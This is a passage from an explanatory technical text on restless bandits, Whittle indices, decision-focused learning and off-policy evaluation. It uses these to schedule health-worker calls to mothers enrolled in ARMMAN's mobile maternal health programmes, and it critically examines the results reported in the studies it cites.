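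4. **Compare the settling time with the length of the programme.** If the starting mix still matters when people leave, the long-run theorems offer little comfort. The planner should then look for people who will be lost unless they receive early and repeated calls, and simulate a rule that gives them priority.

5. **Vary the budget slightly.** A programme may sit close to a boundary where the calls run out exactly between two states. For a population of women like Meena, this happens when the budget covers 43 per cent of them, enough to call every disengaged woman and nobody else. Small populations lose the most near such a boundary.

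6. **Add events that affect everyone.** All the large-population results rely on individual luck averaging out, and a network outage does not average out. Niño-Mora describes work by Brown and Zhang on problems where a shared random process changes the budget, rewards or transitions. Their policy based on a Lagrangian relaxation was not asymptotically optimal there, but one based on a "dynamic fluid relaxation" was.

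7. **Repeat the simulations with other plausible probabilities.** The planner should keep the indices fixed and change the simulated women's behaviour, especially their response to calls. A rule that loses 1 per cent when the probabilities are right could lose much more when they are wrong, and an alternative that plans further ahead may depend on the same mistaken numbers.

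## Estimating how each person responds to a call

The index calculations so far used four known probabilities for each woman. ARMMAN knows none of them when a woman enrols in mMitra, because it has only her registration form. It can soon learn from her phone records how she listens without service calls, but it can't learn how she responds to a call until she receives one. Verma, Verma and colleagues (2023) report in *Decision-Focused Evaluation* that more than 80 per cent of the women in ARMMAN's field studies received no service call during the study.

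### How small errors reorder the list

The two-state formula, discounted uplift divided by one minus discounted persistence, shows how accurate the estimates need to be. When neither of the invented mothers compared earlier is engaged and β = 0.95, A's index is 0.85 and B's is 0.53, so A should receive the call. The table shows what happens if the planner gets some of the probabilities wrong.

| Planner's mistake | A's index | B's index | Who is first |
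|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.53 | A |
| A's chance of re-engaging after a call: 0.38, not 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | B |
| A's chance of staying engaged without a call: 0.68, not 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.53 | B |
| Both of A's chances 0.06 too low, B's chance of re-engaging after a call 0.06 too high | 0.58 | 0.60 | B |

The second row shows an error in uplift and the third an error in persistence. In the last row, three errors of 6 percentage points are enough to reverse the order. In the earlier programme with 500 women of each type and 83 calls a week, this reversal would cut the number of extra women engaged in an average week from 83 to 47.

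An error of one percentage point in uplift also changes A's index more than B's, by 0.028 compared with 0.012, because A's higher persistence multiplies the error as well as the benefit.

The planner cannot estimate one woman's response this precisely from her own records. If her true chance of re-engaging after a call is 50 per cent, an estimate from 70 calls would still typically be off by about 6 percentage points. A woman is in the programme for about 80 weeks and is unlikely to get even one call, so the planner has to use other women's records as well.

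### Grouping past participants

Mate and colleagues pooled the records of similar women, using 4,238 who had enrolled between May and July 2020. They tried four ways of grouping them. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the women's observed probabilities and their group's probabilities, for 40 groups averaging 106 women each.

| How the method forms groups | Error | Standard deviation of group size |
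|---|---|---|
| Similar registration data | 0.228 | 74 |
| Hand-made categories of registration data, merged by listening with and without calls | 0.223 | 218 |
| The same categories, merged by listening without calls only | 0.222 | 295 |
| Similar listening without calls | 0.027 | 78 |

They chose the last method and then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict a woman's group from her registration data. Each newcomer gets the probabilities of her predicted group, including its members' average response to a call.

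The error of 0.027 is misleadingly low because this method groups women by the same probabilities that the error measures. It also excludes mistakes in assigning newcomers to groups. For SAHELI, Verma and colleagues tried assigning newcomers by registration data, by their first six weeks of listening, or by both. The average errors in the predicted chances without a call were 0.40, 0.38 and 0.37, respectively. These errors are large, since guessing 0.5 for every woman would give an average error of only 0.25 if the true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some of the measured error probably arises because a woman's "true" chance is itself estimated from a short record. Three weeks in one state, for example, can only give an estimate of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

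The team chose registration data alone, although it was slightly less accurate than the other options, because it spread the women more evenly among the groups. Women in the same group and state have the same index, so if the top group contains more women than there are calls, the system has to choose among them at random.

The number of groups is also a compromise. Using more groups fits the women's listening better, but leaves fewer calls to learn from in each group. Even with 40 groups, a few had no data on some responses to calls, and Mate and colleagues filled the gaps with a rule of thumb. SAHELI uses 20 groups.

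Pooling relies on two assumptions that the listening records cannot confirm. The first is that women who listen alike without calls also respond alike to calls. A woman whose messages arrive at a bad time and a woman who has lost interest may have identical records, but a call can fix the time slot much more easily than the lack of interest. The second is that the women who received calls resemble the rest of their group. *Learn to Intervene* (Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) used records of 3,031 women, of whom health workers had visited 1,559, chosen because they seemed more likely to drop out. If such women would have listened less anyway, simply comparing them with the women who were not visited makes the visits look less useful than they were.

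### Predicting first and ranking afterwards

A group gives all its members the same probabilities. A neural network can instead predict a separate set for each woman. It takes her registration data x and produces four probabilities, P = f_w(x), where w stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded histories most likely, by minimising the loss

L(w) = − Σ log P_i(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

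where the sum runs over every woman i and every recorded week t. If a woman re-engages without a call, a model that gave this a 10 per cent chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one that gave it 40 per cent adds 0.9. The planner then computes Whittle indices from the predictions. Researchers call this *two-stage learning*, because the prediction stage takes no account of the ranking that follows.

The loss gives every recorded week the same weight. In one set of ARMMAN data, with 18 calls a week for 639 women, about 97 per cent of the terms describe weeks without a call. A model can therefore fit the records well and still predict poorly how women respond to calls, which is half of what is needed to estimate uplift.

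### Training on the quality of the calls

*Decision-focused learning* trains the same kind of network on the results of the decisions it leads to. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, developed a version for the Whittle rule. In each round of training, a program predicts the probabilities, computes the indices, works out whom the rule would call and estimates how much listening would result. It then adjusts the weights to increase that estimate. To find the right direction, it uses the chain rule:

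dEval/dw = dEval/dπ × dπ/dW × dW/dP × dP/dw

Here W stands for the Whittle indices, π for the calling policy and Eval for the policy's estimated value. Standard software computes the last factor, the effect of the weights on the predicted probabilities, but the other three take more work to compute.

**From probabilities to indices (dW/dP).** A binary search finds an index but doesn't show how it changes with the transition probabilities. Wang and colleagues first compute the index, then write it as the solution of a set of linear equations. When the subsidy equals a state's index, calling and not calling are equally good in that state, so it has two Bellman equations, one for each action. Each of the other M − 1 states has one equation, for its best action. This gives M + 1 equations for M + 1 unknowns, the M state values and the index. The transition probabilities are coefficients in these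 equations, so the program can differentiate the solution with respect to them.

For two states, the earlier formula gives the same derivatives. When A is not engaged, her index rises by 2.84 for each unit increase in her chance of re-engaging after a call, and by 2.41 for each unit increase in her chance of staying engaged without a call. Her chance of staying engaged after a call does not affect the index.

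**From indices to calls (dπ/dW).** Strictly calling the top K women gives no useful derivative, because a tiny change in an index usually changes nobody's place on the list. Wang and colleagues replace this with a *soft top-k* rule, which gives each woman a probability of being called. A common version is

π_i = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(W_i − θ)/τ))

where τ sets how soft the rule is and θ is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to K. With one call, τ = 0.1 and indices of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20, the three women's chances are about 0.55, 0.43 and 0.02. Raising the second woman's index now changes the policy slightly. The effect is greatest for women near the cut-off, so training concentrates on them.

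**From calls to results (dEval/dπ).** The program cannot test each new policy on real mothers, so it uses *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates a policy's results from records collected under a different one. It gives more weight to histories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a history up to week t is

ρ_t = product over weeks 1 to t of π(action taken) ÷ π_old(action taken).

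Suppose the old policy called 3 per cent of women at random each week, and the new one would call a particular woman with probability 0.6. Each week she received a call multiplies her weight ρ by 0.6 ÷ 0.03 = 20, and each week she didn't multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.97 = 0.41. For each woman and week, the estimated reward is the average of ρ × reward over the recorded histories, divided by the average of ρ. The program discounts these estimates and then adds them up.

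Wang and colleagues tested the method on records from women whom ARMMAN had called in a fixed order during the 2021 trial. Each test group had 639 women and 18 calls a week for seven weeks, or 126 calls. By the off-policy estimate, the two-stage model's calls led to about 15 more messages heard than making no calls, which was no better than calling women at random, while decision-focused learning led to about 50 more than making no calls. Decision-focused learning also did better in a simulator built from the records, although the two-stage model predicted the transitions more accurately.

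The method is practical because it works on one woman at a time, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of women. Earlier decision-focused methods differentiated through the joint problem and could not handle even 30 people.

### Why a less accurate model can choose better

A planner with K calls needs to know which K women have the highest indices. A model that overestimates every woman's index by half still selects the right women, despite its poor predictions. Errors also do no harm if they concern women far from the cut-off, or probabilities that barely affect the index. Two-stage training penalizes these errors as heavily as those that change who gets a call.

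In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues used both kinds of model to schedule real calls in a trial, and the results also favoured decision-focused learning. They then compared the models, estimating the women's actual probabilities from what happened during the trial.

| | Decision-focused | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in probabilities, all women | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average error, women who belonged in the top K | 0.35 | 0.37 |
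| Share of the model's top K who belonged there | 41% | 22% |

The decision-focused model was less accurate overall but slightly more accurate for the top K women, who mattered most, and it identified almost twice as many of them. Its predicted indices had two peaks, as though it had separated the women to call from the rest, while the two-stage model's had one. However, the top K is itself estimated from the responses of the few women who received calls.

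In the three field studies in *Decision-Focused Evaluation*, accuracy and results were also only loosely related. The system did best in April 2021, when its root-mean-square error was 0.38, although the error was lowest in May 2022, at 0.35. In January 2022 it was 0.45. The studies differed in their participants, length and number of calls, so this is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy. Verma and colleagues recommend judging a model by applying Spearman's footrule to the top of the list. The footrule adds up how many places each person has moved between two rankings. They found that this measure explained the system's results better than the error in the probabilities did.

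### When off-policy estimates mislead

The main weakness of decision-focused learning is that it depends on off-policy estimates. Suppose again that the old policy called 3 per cent of women at random, and a new policy would call a certain kind of woman only in week 3. Only about 2.5 per cent of such women would have a matching seven-week history, so each matching history represents 40 women. If the new policy makes two calls, the match rate falls below one in a thousand. A few women who happened to listen well can then make a bad policy look excellent. Training makes this worse because it searches for policies with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only by luck.

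Dividing by the average weight makes the estimate steadier but doesn't make up for missing data. ARMMAN's data contain only one history for each woman. If the averages are taken over a single history, its weight cancels out and the estimate is just her recorded listening, whatever the new policy would have done. A useful estimate therefore has to pool data from different women, which again raises the question of how alike they are. If the old policy never called a certain kind of woman, we can't use reweighting to estimate how she would respond to a call.

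*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) lists three known problems: high variance, unreliable confidence intervals and conclusions that depend on the choice of estimator. The paper deals with simpler bandits whose rewards arrive late. A simulator built from the records gives steadier results, but someone has to fill in the missing responses to calls. If both kinds of estimate favour the same model, the case for it is stronger, though both may be affected by the same gaps in the data.

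More recent work has extended decision-focused learning to models that learn while making decisions. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) proves the first limits on regret for this setting and tests its algorithms on a knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a limit. *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback* (Benslimane, Ye and colleagues, 2026) handles the case where the planner sees only part of the result of each decision. Neither method is designed for people whose states carry over from week to week. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes decisions over several periods as a natural next step and lists off-policy evaluation among the largely unexplored problems.

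### Learning while making calls

A planner can also learn from each week's calls and update the next list. The planner then has to balance *exploitation*, calling the women who seem most likely to benefit, against *exploration*, calling women whose response is uncertain in order to learn about it.

**Whittle-index Q-learning.** For each person, the WIQL method in *Learn to Intervene* estimates Q(s, a), the long-term value of taking action a in state s, without estimating transition probabilities. After each period, it moves this estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the person's new state. The index is Q(s, 1) − Q(s, 0). In each period, the planner chooses either people at random or those with the highest indices, and random choices become rarer over time.

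Biswas and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values if the planner tries every action in every state infinitely often for every person. The difference between the two values does not equal the Whittle index in general, although they treat it as the index. The Q values include no passive subsidy, so later calls count as free. For A and B when not engaged, the differences converge to 0.50 and 0.45, while the Whittle indices are 0.85 and 0.53, so A still ranks first but by a much smaller margin.

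A simulation tested WIQL, which uses Q-learning, over 80 weeks of a maternal health programme in which women could be self-motivated, persuadable or a lost cause. In every 50 women, ten were likely to respond well to a visit when persuadable. When each health worker could make five visits a week, WIQL did only slightly better than the alternatives, which included random visits. With ten or fifteen visits, it did clearly better. Mate and colleagues rejected Q-learning for ARMMAN because it needs either identical people or thousands of observations of each person.

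**Optimistic Whittle indices.** *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced UCWhittle, which keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for each person, state and action. It picks the probabilities in each person's range that give the highest future value, computes the Whittle index from them and calls the K people with the highest indices. A person with little data has a wide range, which tends to raise their index. If the call goes badly, the range narrows and the index falls.

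With two states, the width of the range is

√(4 × ln(8N × t⁴ ÷ δ) ÷ n)

where n is the number of times the planner has seen this person in this state under this action, t is the number of the current episode and δ is a small allowed chance of error. The width limits the total difference from the observed frequencies, which can never exceed 2. For 7,668 women, the size of the group whose calls the restless bandit scheduled in ARMMAN's 2021 trial, the formula would therefore rule out nothing about a woman's response until she had received at least 12 calls in the same state.

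UCWhittle's total regret over T episodes is guaranteed to grow no faster than N × H × √(T log T), apart from constant factors, where H is the number of periods observed in each episode. Its average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero. But the proof, like those for drifting probabilities, bounds regret in the relaxed problem. It also assumes that everyone returns to the same starting state at the beginning of each episode, which is impossible when the planner is calling mothers during pregnancy, because they can't repeat the pregnancy under another policy.

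The main simulations had eight people, 40 episodes of 20 periods, and three calls per period, enough for 38 per cent of the people. UCWhittle had lower regret than the other learning methods, and WIQL did about as well as random calls. UCWhittle generally stabilised within 600 periods, which would be more than 11 years if calls were weekly. Shisher and colleagues later extended UCWhittle to the drifting probabilities described earlier.

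**Sharing information between people.** Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*, designed a method called BCoR for programmes with few calls and little time. It models a woman's chance of being engaged after a call in state s as

Φ(x × c_s + m_t + u_s + b_0 × v_0 + b_1 × v_1)

where the function Φ converts any number into a probability. The effects c_s of her registration data x, and the changes over time m_t, are common to everyone. Her own response to a call is u_s. The terms v_0 and v_1 describe how she behaves without calls when not engaged and when engaged, and the common factors b_0 and b_1 determine how much this says about her response. Every call therefore provides some information about women who have never had one, and so does every week without a call.

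The model is Bayesian. It starts with a broad range of possible parameter values and narrows it as data arrive. Each week, the planner draws one set of values at random from those that remain plausible, computes Whittle indices as if they were correct, and calls the K women with the highest indices. This is *Thompson sampling*, named after William Thompson, who studied the two-treatment problem. When a woman's response to calls is still uncertain, the values drawn for her are sometimes high enough to earn her a call, so the planner doesn't need a separate rule for exploration.

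BCoR has no regret guarantee. Liang and colleagues tested it on 400 simulated people over 50 periods, with ten calls per period. When registration data helped predict behaviour and the probabilities were fixed, its gain over random calls was more than double that of the next best method. When people had nothing in common to learn from, no method did significantly better than random calls.

In a simulation based on ARMMAN's data, with 500 women, 40 weeks and ten calls a week, the reported engagement was 61 per cent higher than under the next best method. This figure must compare gains over random calls, because ten calls a week could not increase total listening by that much. UCWhittle did worse than random calls but recovered when the programme lasted longer. The simulation favours a method that uses registration data, because the simulated women's probabilities came from ARMMAN's estimates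 based on those data. SAHELI's errors of around 0.40 suggest that real mothers are much harder to predict.

Another approach is to estimate the probabilities first and plan as though they were correct. Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* that the data needed for a near-optimal plan then grow only as a fixed power of N, even when everyone is different. For identical people, they also show that, under suitable conditions, small errors change the linear program's solution only in the one state where some people get calls and others don't. This is reassuring about ranking states, but ARMMAN has the harder problem of ranking women who differ. The proofs also assume a simulator that can supply unlimited observations of any person under either action, whereas ARMMAN has to use a real call each time it observes a response.

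### What exploration costs

Exploration is needed only to learn how women respond to calls, because the phone records already show how every woman listens when she is not called. Exploratory calls give up the benefit that the same calls would have brought to other women. In the invented programme with 500 women like A and 500 like B, a call to a disengaged woman like A gains one engaged week on average, and a call to a woman chosen at random gains about 0.47. If the planner chose eight of the 83 weekly calls at random, the programme would lose about 5 per cent of its gain. A new programme that made all its calls at random would lose about half.

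How much a program learns from random calls depends on whether it pools data across women. Eight random calls a week among 1,000 women would reach each woman about once every 125 weeks, by which time she would have left. But if SAHELI made 100 of its 1,000 weekly calls at random, it could pool the results by group and state. It has 20 groups with two states each, so each of the 40 combinations would get 2.5 random calls a week if the calls were evenly spread. After 28 weeks, each would have 70, enough to estimate a group's response in that state to within about 6 percentage points. Random calls would also show the responses of women the rule would otherwise never choose, and provide the varied histories that off-policy evaluation needs.

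Exploration disadvantages the women enrolled now, while most of what the planner learns will help those who enrol later. Biswas and colleagues warn that a random choice could pass over a patient in critical need. They suggest contacting everyone in the highest-risk group, if it is small enough, and exploring only among the rest, although this may weaken the guarantee that the estimates converge.

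## When behaviour depends on history

The models so far use one probability that a woman will listen next week if she is engaged now and another if she is not. If her earlier weeks also affect whether she listens, even perfect estimates of these two probabilities will describe her behaviour badly.

### The evidence in the listening records

A Markov model of *order* h predicts the next state from the last h states instead of only the last one. In *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023), Danassis, Verma and colleagues fitted models of orders 1 to 7 to mMitra listening records. They classed each week as engaged or not and estimated the probabilities by counting. At order 2, for example, the chance of listening after an engaged week and then a missed one is the share of such pairs that were followed by an engaged week.

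They then calculated the log-likelihood of each woman's record. This is the two-stage training loss from earlier with its sign reversed, so it is negative, and a value closer to zero means a better fit. The average was about 10 per cent better at order 2 than at order 1, and up to 23 per cent better at order 7. Lalan, Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation for Kilkari in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* and found an improvement of up to 15 per cent at order 6. Both teams concluded that the women's behaviour is not Markovian.

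A better fit does not prove that behaviour depends on history. A higher-order model always fits its training data at least as well as a lower-order model, because the lower-order model is the special case in which the extra weeks have no effect. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns* (Singer, Helic and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated the problem with random clicks among 26 options. Each click was independent of the earlier ones, yet the log-likelihood rose with every increase in order. The paper recommends methods that penalise extra parameters, or a test on data not used to fit the model. Neither ARMMAN paper describes using such a method or test.

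Still, overfitting can explain very little of the mMitra result. An unnecessary parameter raises the total log-likelihood by about half a unit on average. With two actions, the order-7 model has 252 more probabilities than the order-1 model, so chance would add about 126 units. The records that Danassis and colleagues used cover about 11,000 women for 31 weeks, and their total log-likelihood would be around −130,000. Chance would therefore improve the fit by about 0.1 per cent. Overfitting was a much bigger problem with Singer and colleagues' random clicks, because an order-5 model of 26 options has almost 300 million probabilities.

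How the opening weeks are handled could matter more. An order-7 model can't make a full prediction until week 8, so in a 31-week record it predicts 24 weeks, while an order-1 model predicts 30. If the calculation leaves out the earlier weeks, the order-7 total is 20 per cent closer to zero than the order-1 total for that reason alone. At order 2 the difference is about 3 per cent. Danassis and colleagues do not say how they handled this, so the 10 per cent improvement at order 2 is better evidence than the 23 per cent at order 7.

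### Differences between people can look like memory

Suppose half the women listen each week with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. Every week is independent, so nobody's past affects her future. If we pool the records, the chance of an engaged week after one engaged week is

(0.9² + 0.1²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82.

After two engaged weeks, the probability that the woman engages the following week is (0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.89. The second week seems to matter only because it makes it more likely that she belongs to the first group.

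In this population, the log-likelihood per predicted week improves by 13 per cent at order 2 and by 30 per cent at order 7. The mMitra figures rise similarly, from 10 to 23 per cent. We could therefore expect roughly the mMitra result if women differed greatly and had no memory, so we can't use it to tell whether the improvement comes from memory or from differences between women.

The comparison also tests a simpler model than the one ARMMAN used. SAHELI's 20 groups already account for some of these differences. A fairer test would fit a separate set of probabilities to each group, then check whether adding past weeks still improves predictions on unseen records.

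*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test of the Markov property. It uses one model to predict the next state from the present state and action, and another to predict the previous state from the same information. If the process is Markov, the present contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the two models' errors should be unrelated. The test checks this for many functions of the states. If it rejects the Markov property, the researcher adds another past period to the state and repeats the test.

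Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes, with a decision about insulin every hour. The test rejected states containing one, two or three hours of history, but not those containing four. They then estimated the value of the treatment policy learned from each version, where higher is better. The value was −90.8 with one hour of history, −52.6 with four, and between −54.9 and −65.1 with five to ten, so adding more history than necessary made the policy somewhat worse.

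Extra history does not always restore the Markov property. In another example from Shi and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a listener hears it on the correct side 70 per cent of the time. Every sound adds some information about where the tiger is, so no fixed number of past sounds is enough. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the Markov property held and the test rejected it about as often as expected by chance. A woman's type is hidden in the same way. With enough pooled records, the test should keep rejecting the Markov property in the two-group example however many past weeks the state includes, although each extra week would add less information.

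A hidden condition can also affect everybody at once. During a network outage, two missed weeks are a stronger sign of trouble than one, even if no woman's own behaviour depends on her history. Amiri, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2025) study restless bandits whose transition probabilities depend on a hidden environment that switches over time in *MARBLE*. They prove that a form of Q-learning still converges to the correct Whittle indices under a relaxed indexability condition, and test it in a simulated recommender system.

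The remedy depends on the explanation. If a woman's past weeks directly affect her behaviour, the state must include them, because part of a call's benefit comes from changing the history that affects later weeks. If women only differ from one another, two states are enough, but the planner needs separate probabilities for each woman, and her history is useful only for inferring her type. In the two-group example, the number of engaged weeks out of the last seven contains all the useful information, so eight values can replace 128 possible histories.

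Confusing the two can make a call look far too valuable. In the two-group example, a call that gets a woman to listen next week has no effect on the weeks after that. But in a pooled order-1 model, her estimated persistence is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so without discounting the call appears to be worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8 times its true value. Assigning calls at random would expose the mistake. If the women who were called listened more than the others for only a week, the apparent persistence would have come from differences between women.

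### Putting past weeks into the state

WHIRL's eight-state version includes three weeks of listening in the state. A planner can include any number of weeks h in the same way, and the Bellman equation and the Whittle index then apply as before.

If the state records a binary result for each of the last h weeks, there are 2^h possible states. Each can lead to only two states, because next week's state drops the oldest result and adds a new one. A model with two actions therefore needs 2 × 2^h probabilities. If a woman's response also depends on which of those weeks included a call, the number of states rises to 4^h.

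| Weeks in the state | States, listening only | Probabilities, listening only | Probabilities, listening and past calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 256 | 16,384 |

Danassis and colleagues object that this takes too much computation and too much data. When each week has only two possible states, the data are the bigger problem. The fast programs described earlier can handle 128 states, but a programme that makes 45 calls a week collects only about 1,000 responses in 23 weeks, or about eight for each of the 128 histories, even if the calls were spread evenly and all the women shared the same probabilities. The planner would also have to test the larger model for indexability.

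A smaller summary of the past may be enough. Kilkari automatically removes women who listen to less than 25 per cent of the message content for six weeks in a row. A woman who has had five bad weeks in a row is therefore closer to removal than one who has just had her first, even if their listening habits are the same. The planner can represent this rule by counting consecutive bad weeks from zero to six, which takes seven states instead of the 64 needed to record whether each of the six weeks was good or bad.

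### Ranking people with a forecasting model

Danassis and colleagues replaced the table of transition probabilities with a forecasting model. Their *Time-series Arm Ranking Index* (TARI), like the Whittle index, is used to choose the people who will benefit most from a call, but it measures that benefit differently.

The forecasting model is an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence and carries information forward from one step to the next. For each of the past eight weeks, it receives the share of the message the woman heard, from 0 to 1, and whether she had a call. It predicts the share she will hear next week. On this scale, the usual 30-second threshold is 0.25, because the longest message lasts 120 seconds. The training examples are eight-week windows slid along past participants' records.

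To rank the women in a given week, the program does the following for each one.

1. It predicts next week's listening if she receives a call now.
2. It adds this prediction to her history as though it had really happened and predicts the following week without a call. It repeats this until her predicted listening falls below 0.25 or the programme ends. The number of the week in which it stops is u.
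3. It goes back to the present and makes the same forecast with no call at all. This gives v.
4. Her index is u ÷ v.

The health workers call the K women with the highest indices. Danassis and colleagues compared one call with none because ARMMAN's participants typically receive at most one call in three months.

Suppose the model predicts that, after a call, Meena, the invented mother from earlier, would hear 0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20 of her next five weekly messages, respectively. Without a call, she would hear 0.32 of the first message and 0.22 of the second. She would drop below the threshold in week 5 with a call and in week 2 without one, so her index is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5.

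The count stops at the first lapse, so a woman who misses one week and then returns is counted the same as one who never listens again. Whole-number counts also produce many ties, which the simulation broke at random. The forecasts have to be accurate several weeks ahead. On the ARMMAN records, the LSTM's average error was 0.20 for the next week and 0.38 when predicting all 23 weeks, which is larger than the threshold itself.

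Consistent errors can still change the TARI index, although Danassis and colleagues argue that they matter less because TARI compares two forecasts from the same model. If every prediction for Meena were 0.08 lower, she would be predicted to lapse in week 4 with a call and in week 1 without one. Her index would rise from 2.5 to 4, even though the predicted gain from the call would still be three weeks.

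### What the ratio leaves out

TARI does not need the Markov property, but it should still give sensible rankings when the property holds. We can check this by replacing its forecasts with expected times. This calculation is ours, not Danassis and colleagues'.

Take an engaged woman who stays engaged next week with probability p0 if she gets no call and p1 if she does. The count stops when she lapses, so only these two probabilities matter. Without a call, the expected time to her first lapse is

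v = 1 ÷ (1 − p0).

If she gets one call now, she is still engaged next week with probability p1, and from then on she can expect the same time as before. So

u = 1 + p1 ÷ (1 − p0).

Dividing one by the other gives

u ÷ v = (1 − p0) + p1 = 1 + (p1 − p0).

The ratio is 1 plus her uplift. How long she tends to stay engaged has cancelled out. The difference keeps it:

u − v = (p1 − p0) ÷ (1 − p0).

If we treat a lapse as final, this is her uplift divided by one minus her persistence, which has the same form as the Whittle formula. Using the ratio instead of the difference can reverse a ranking.

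| Chance of staying engaged, no call | With a call | v | u | u ÷ v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 20 | 20.8 | 1.04 | 0.8 |

The ratio ranks the first woman higher, although a call eventually gains more weeks for the second. The second woman's gain takes 28 weeks to overtake the first woman's, so in a 23-week programme the ratio's ranking would happen to be correct.

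Persistence still has some effect on the ratio for women who are not engaged. For the invented mothers A and B, the ratios when neither is engaged are 2.00 and 1.56, so A comes first, as she does under the Whittle index. The problem is therefore mainly with women who are still listening. Among them, the ratio favours those who would otherwise lapse soon. A call that delays a lapse from week 1 to week 2 scores 2, while one that delays it from week 8 to week 12 scores 1.5. The ratio may suit a programme that wants to prevent imminent dropouts, but it does not maximise engaged weeks.

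### Results with invented participants

Danassis and colleagues first tested TARI on three types of simulated participant. *Habit formers* listen a little less each week without calls and more after a call. If their listening reaches its maximum, it stays there for 8 to 12 weeks whether or not anyone calls. *Motivation-based* participants also listen less each week without calls, but a call returns their listening to its starting level. The third type listens at random, regardless of calls.

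With 90 participants and nine calls a week for 52 weeks, TARI kept 44 per cent more people engaged on average than the Whittle rule, excluding the random type, and 103 per cent more than calling people in rotation. Its lead over the Whittle rule was 38 per cent with one call a week and 89 per cent with 18.

The standard Whittle rule used only whether each person was engaged in the current week. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave it either more past weeks or a finer measure of listening.

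| What the Whittle rule could see | TARI's average lead |
|---|---|
| One week, two levels of listening | 44% |
| Two weeks, two levels | 67% |
| Three weeks, two levels | 70% |
| Five weeks, two levels | 144% |
| One week, five levels | 115% |
| One week, nine levels | 138% |

The Whittle rule did worse with every addition. Extra information should not hurt this much if the planner knew the true probabilities, so the larger models probably did worse because they had too few observations for each state. This supports Danassis and colleagues' warning about data. History might still help a Whittle rule if the model combined rare histories or grouped similar people.

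The test also suited TARI in other ways. The habit formers have the sort of memory that a two-state model leaves out. The participants used for testing also lost interest faster than those used for training. Their typical weekly decline was 0.10, compared with 0.03 for habit formers and 0.05 for motivation-based participants in training. Unlike a fixed table of probabilities, a forecasting model can detect a fast decline from someone's recent listening.

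### Results with ARMMAN's records

The second test used records from a 2022 ARMMAN study of 12,000 women. Danassis and colleagues kept 2,252 of the women for testing, used eight weeks of listening as history and simulated the next 23 weeks with about 45 calls a week. TARI prevented 91 per cent more engagement drops than the Whittle rule and 134 per cent more than rotation. Each prevented drop means one more woman engaged for one week than without calls.

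TARI also chose to call 72 per cent of the women the researchers labelled as at high risk of dropping out, compared with 30 per cent for the Whittle rule. These women had listened at least once in the first six weeks, received no call in the real study and missed the last six weeks. This shows that TARI found women who were about to stop listening, but not that a call would have prevented this.

The appendix gives slightly different totals from the main text. It also reports how long the women listened, and the gap is much smaller on that measure. The table below shows each rule's gain over making no calls, calculated from the appendix.

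| Women called each week | Rule | Extra engaged weeks | Extra hours of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | TARI | 8,338 | 62.7 |
| 2% | Whittle | 4,308 | 46.3 |
| 2% | Rotation | 3,675 | 15.2 |
| 3% | TARI | 9,752 | 77.9 |
| 3% | Whittle | 5,268 | 63.6 |
| 3% | Rotation | 5,506 | 22.6 |
| 4% | TARI | 10,536 | 91.2 |
| 4% | Whittle | 6,184 | 79.6 |
| 4% | Rotation | 7,429 | 30.8 |

TARI is ahead throughout, but its lead in listening time falls from 35 per cent to 15 per cent as the number of calls grows. Some of its extra engaged weeks probably come from women whose listening time rose from just under 30 seconds to just over. At 3 and 4 per cent, calling women in rotation produces more engaged weeks than the Whittle rule but far less listening, so at those levels the Whittle rule is a weak baseline for judging TARI on engaged weeks.

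No woman received a call because of TARI. When the simulation added a call that a woman had not received in real life, or left out one that she had, the researchers used a second forecasting model to estimate how she would have listened. They trained this model on all the records, including those of the test group. All the differences between the rules come from women whose records the second model replaced, so if it is wrong about the effect of a call, the comparison is wrong too. The researchers point out that most women's records needed no replacement, because each rule called only 2 per cent of the women a week, but over 23 weeks this could add up to 46 per cent.

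It seems to greatly exaggerate that effect. In the main results, TARI gained 7,851 engaged weeks from about 1,035 calls, or 7.6 weeks per call. Even rotation gained about three per call. In a real ARMMAN trial described by Verma and colleagues, the more successful of two Whittle rules scheduled 1,800 calls over six weeks and prevented 560 engagement drops, or about 0.3 per call. Benefits had less time to build up in the trial, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference.

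Danassis and colleagues also tried a version that simulated each woman for only one week after her record had to change and then removed her. TARI again did best. But removing women this way leaves each rule with a different set of women at the end, so the totals are hard to compare.

The simulation is a good reason to try TARI in the field, but it is poor evidence of how much better TARI would do there, especially because the model used to choose the calls and the model used to evaluate them were trained on overlapping data in similar ways.

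### Several interventions in Kilkari

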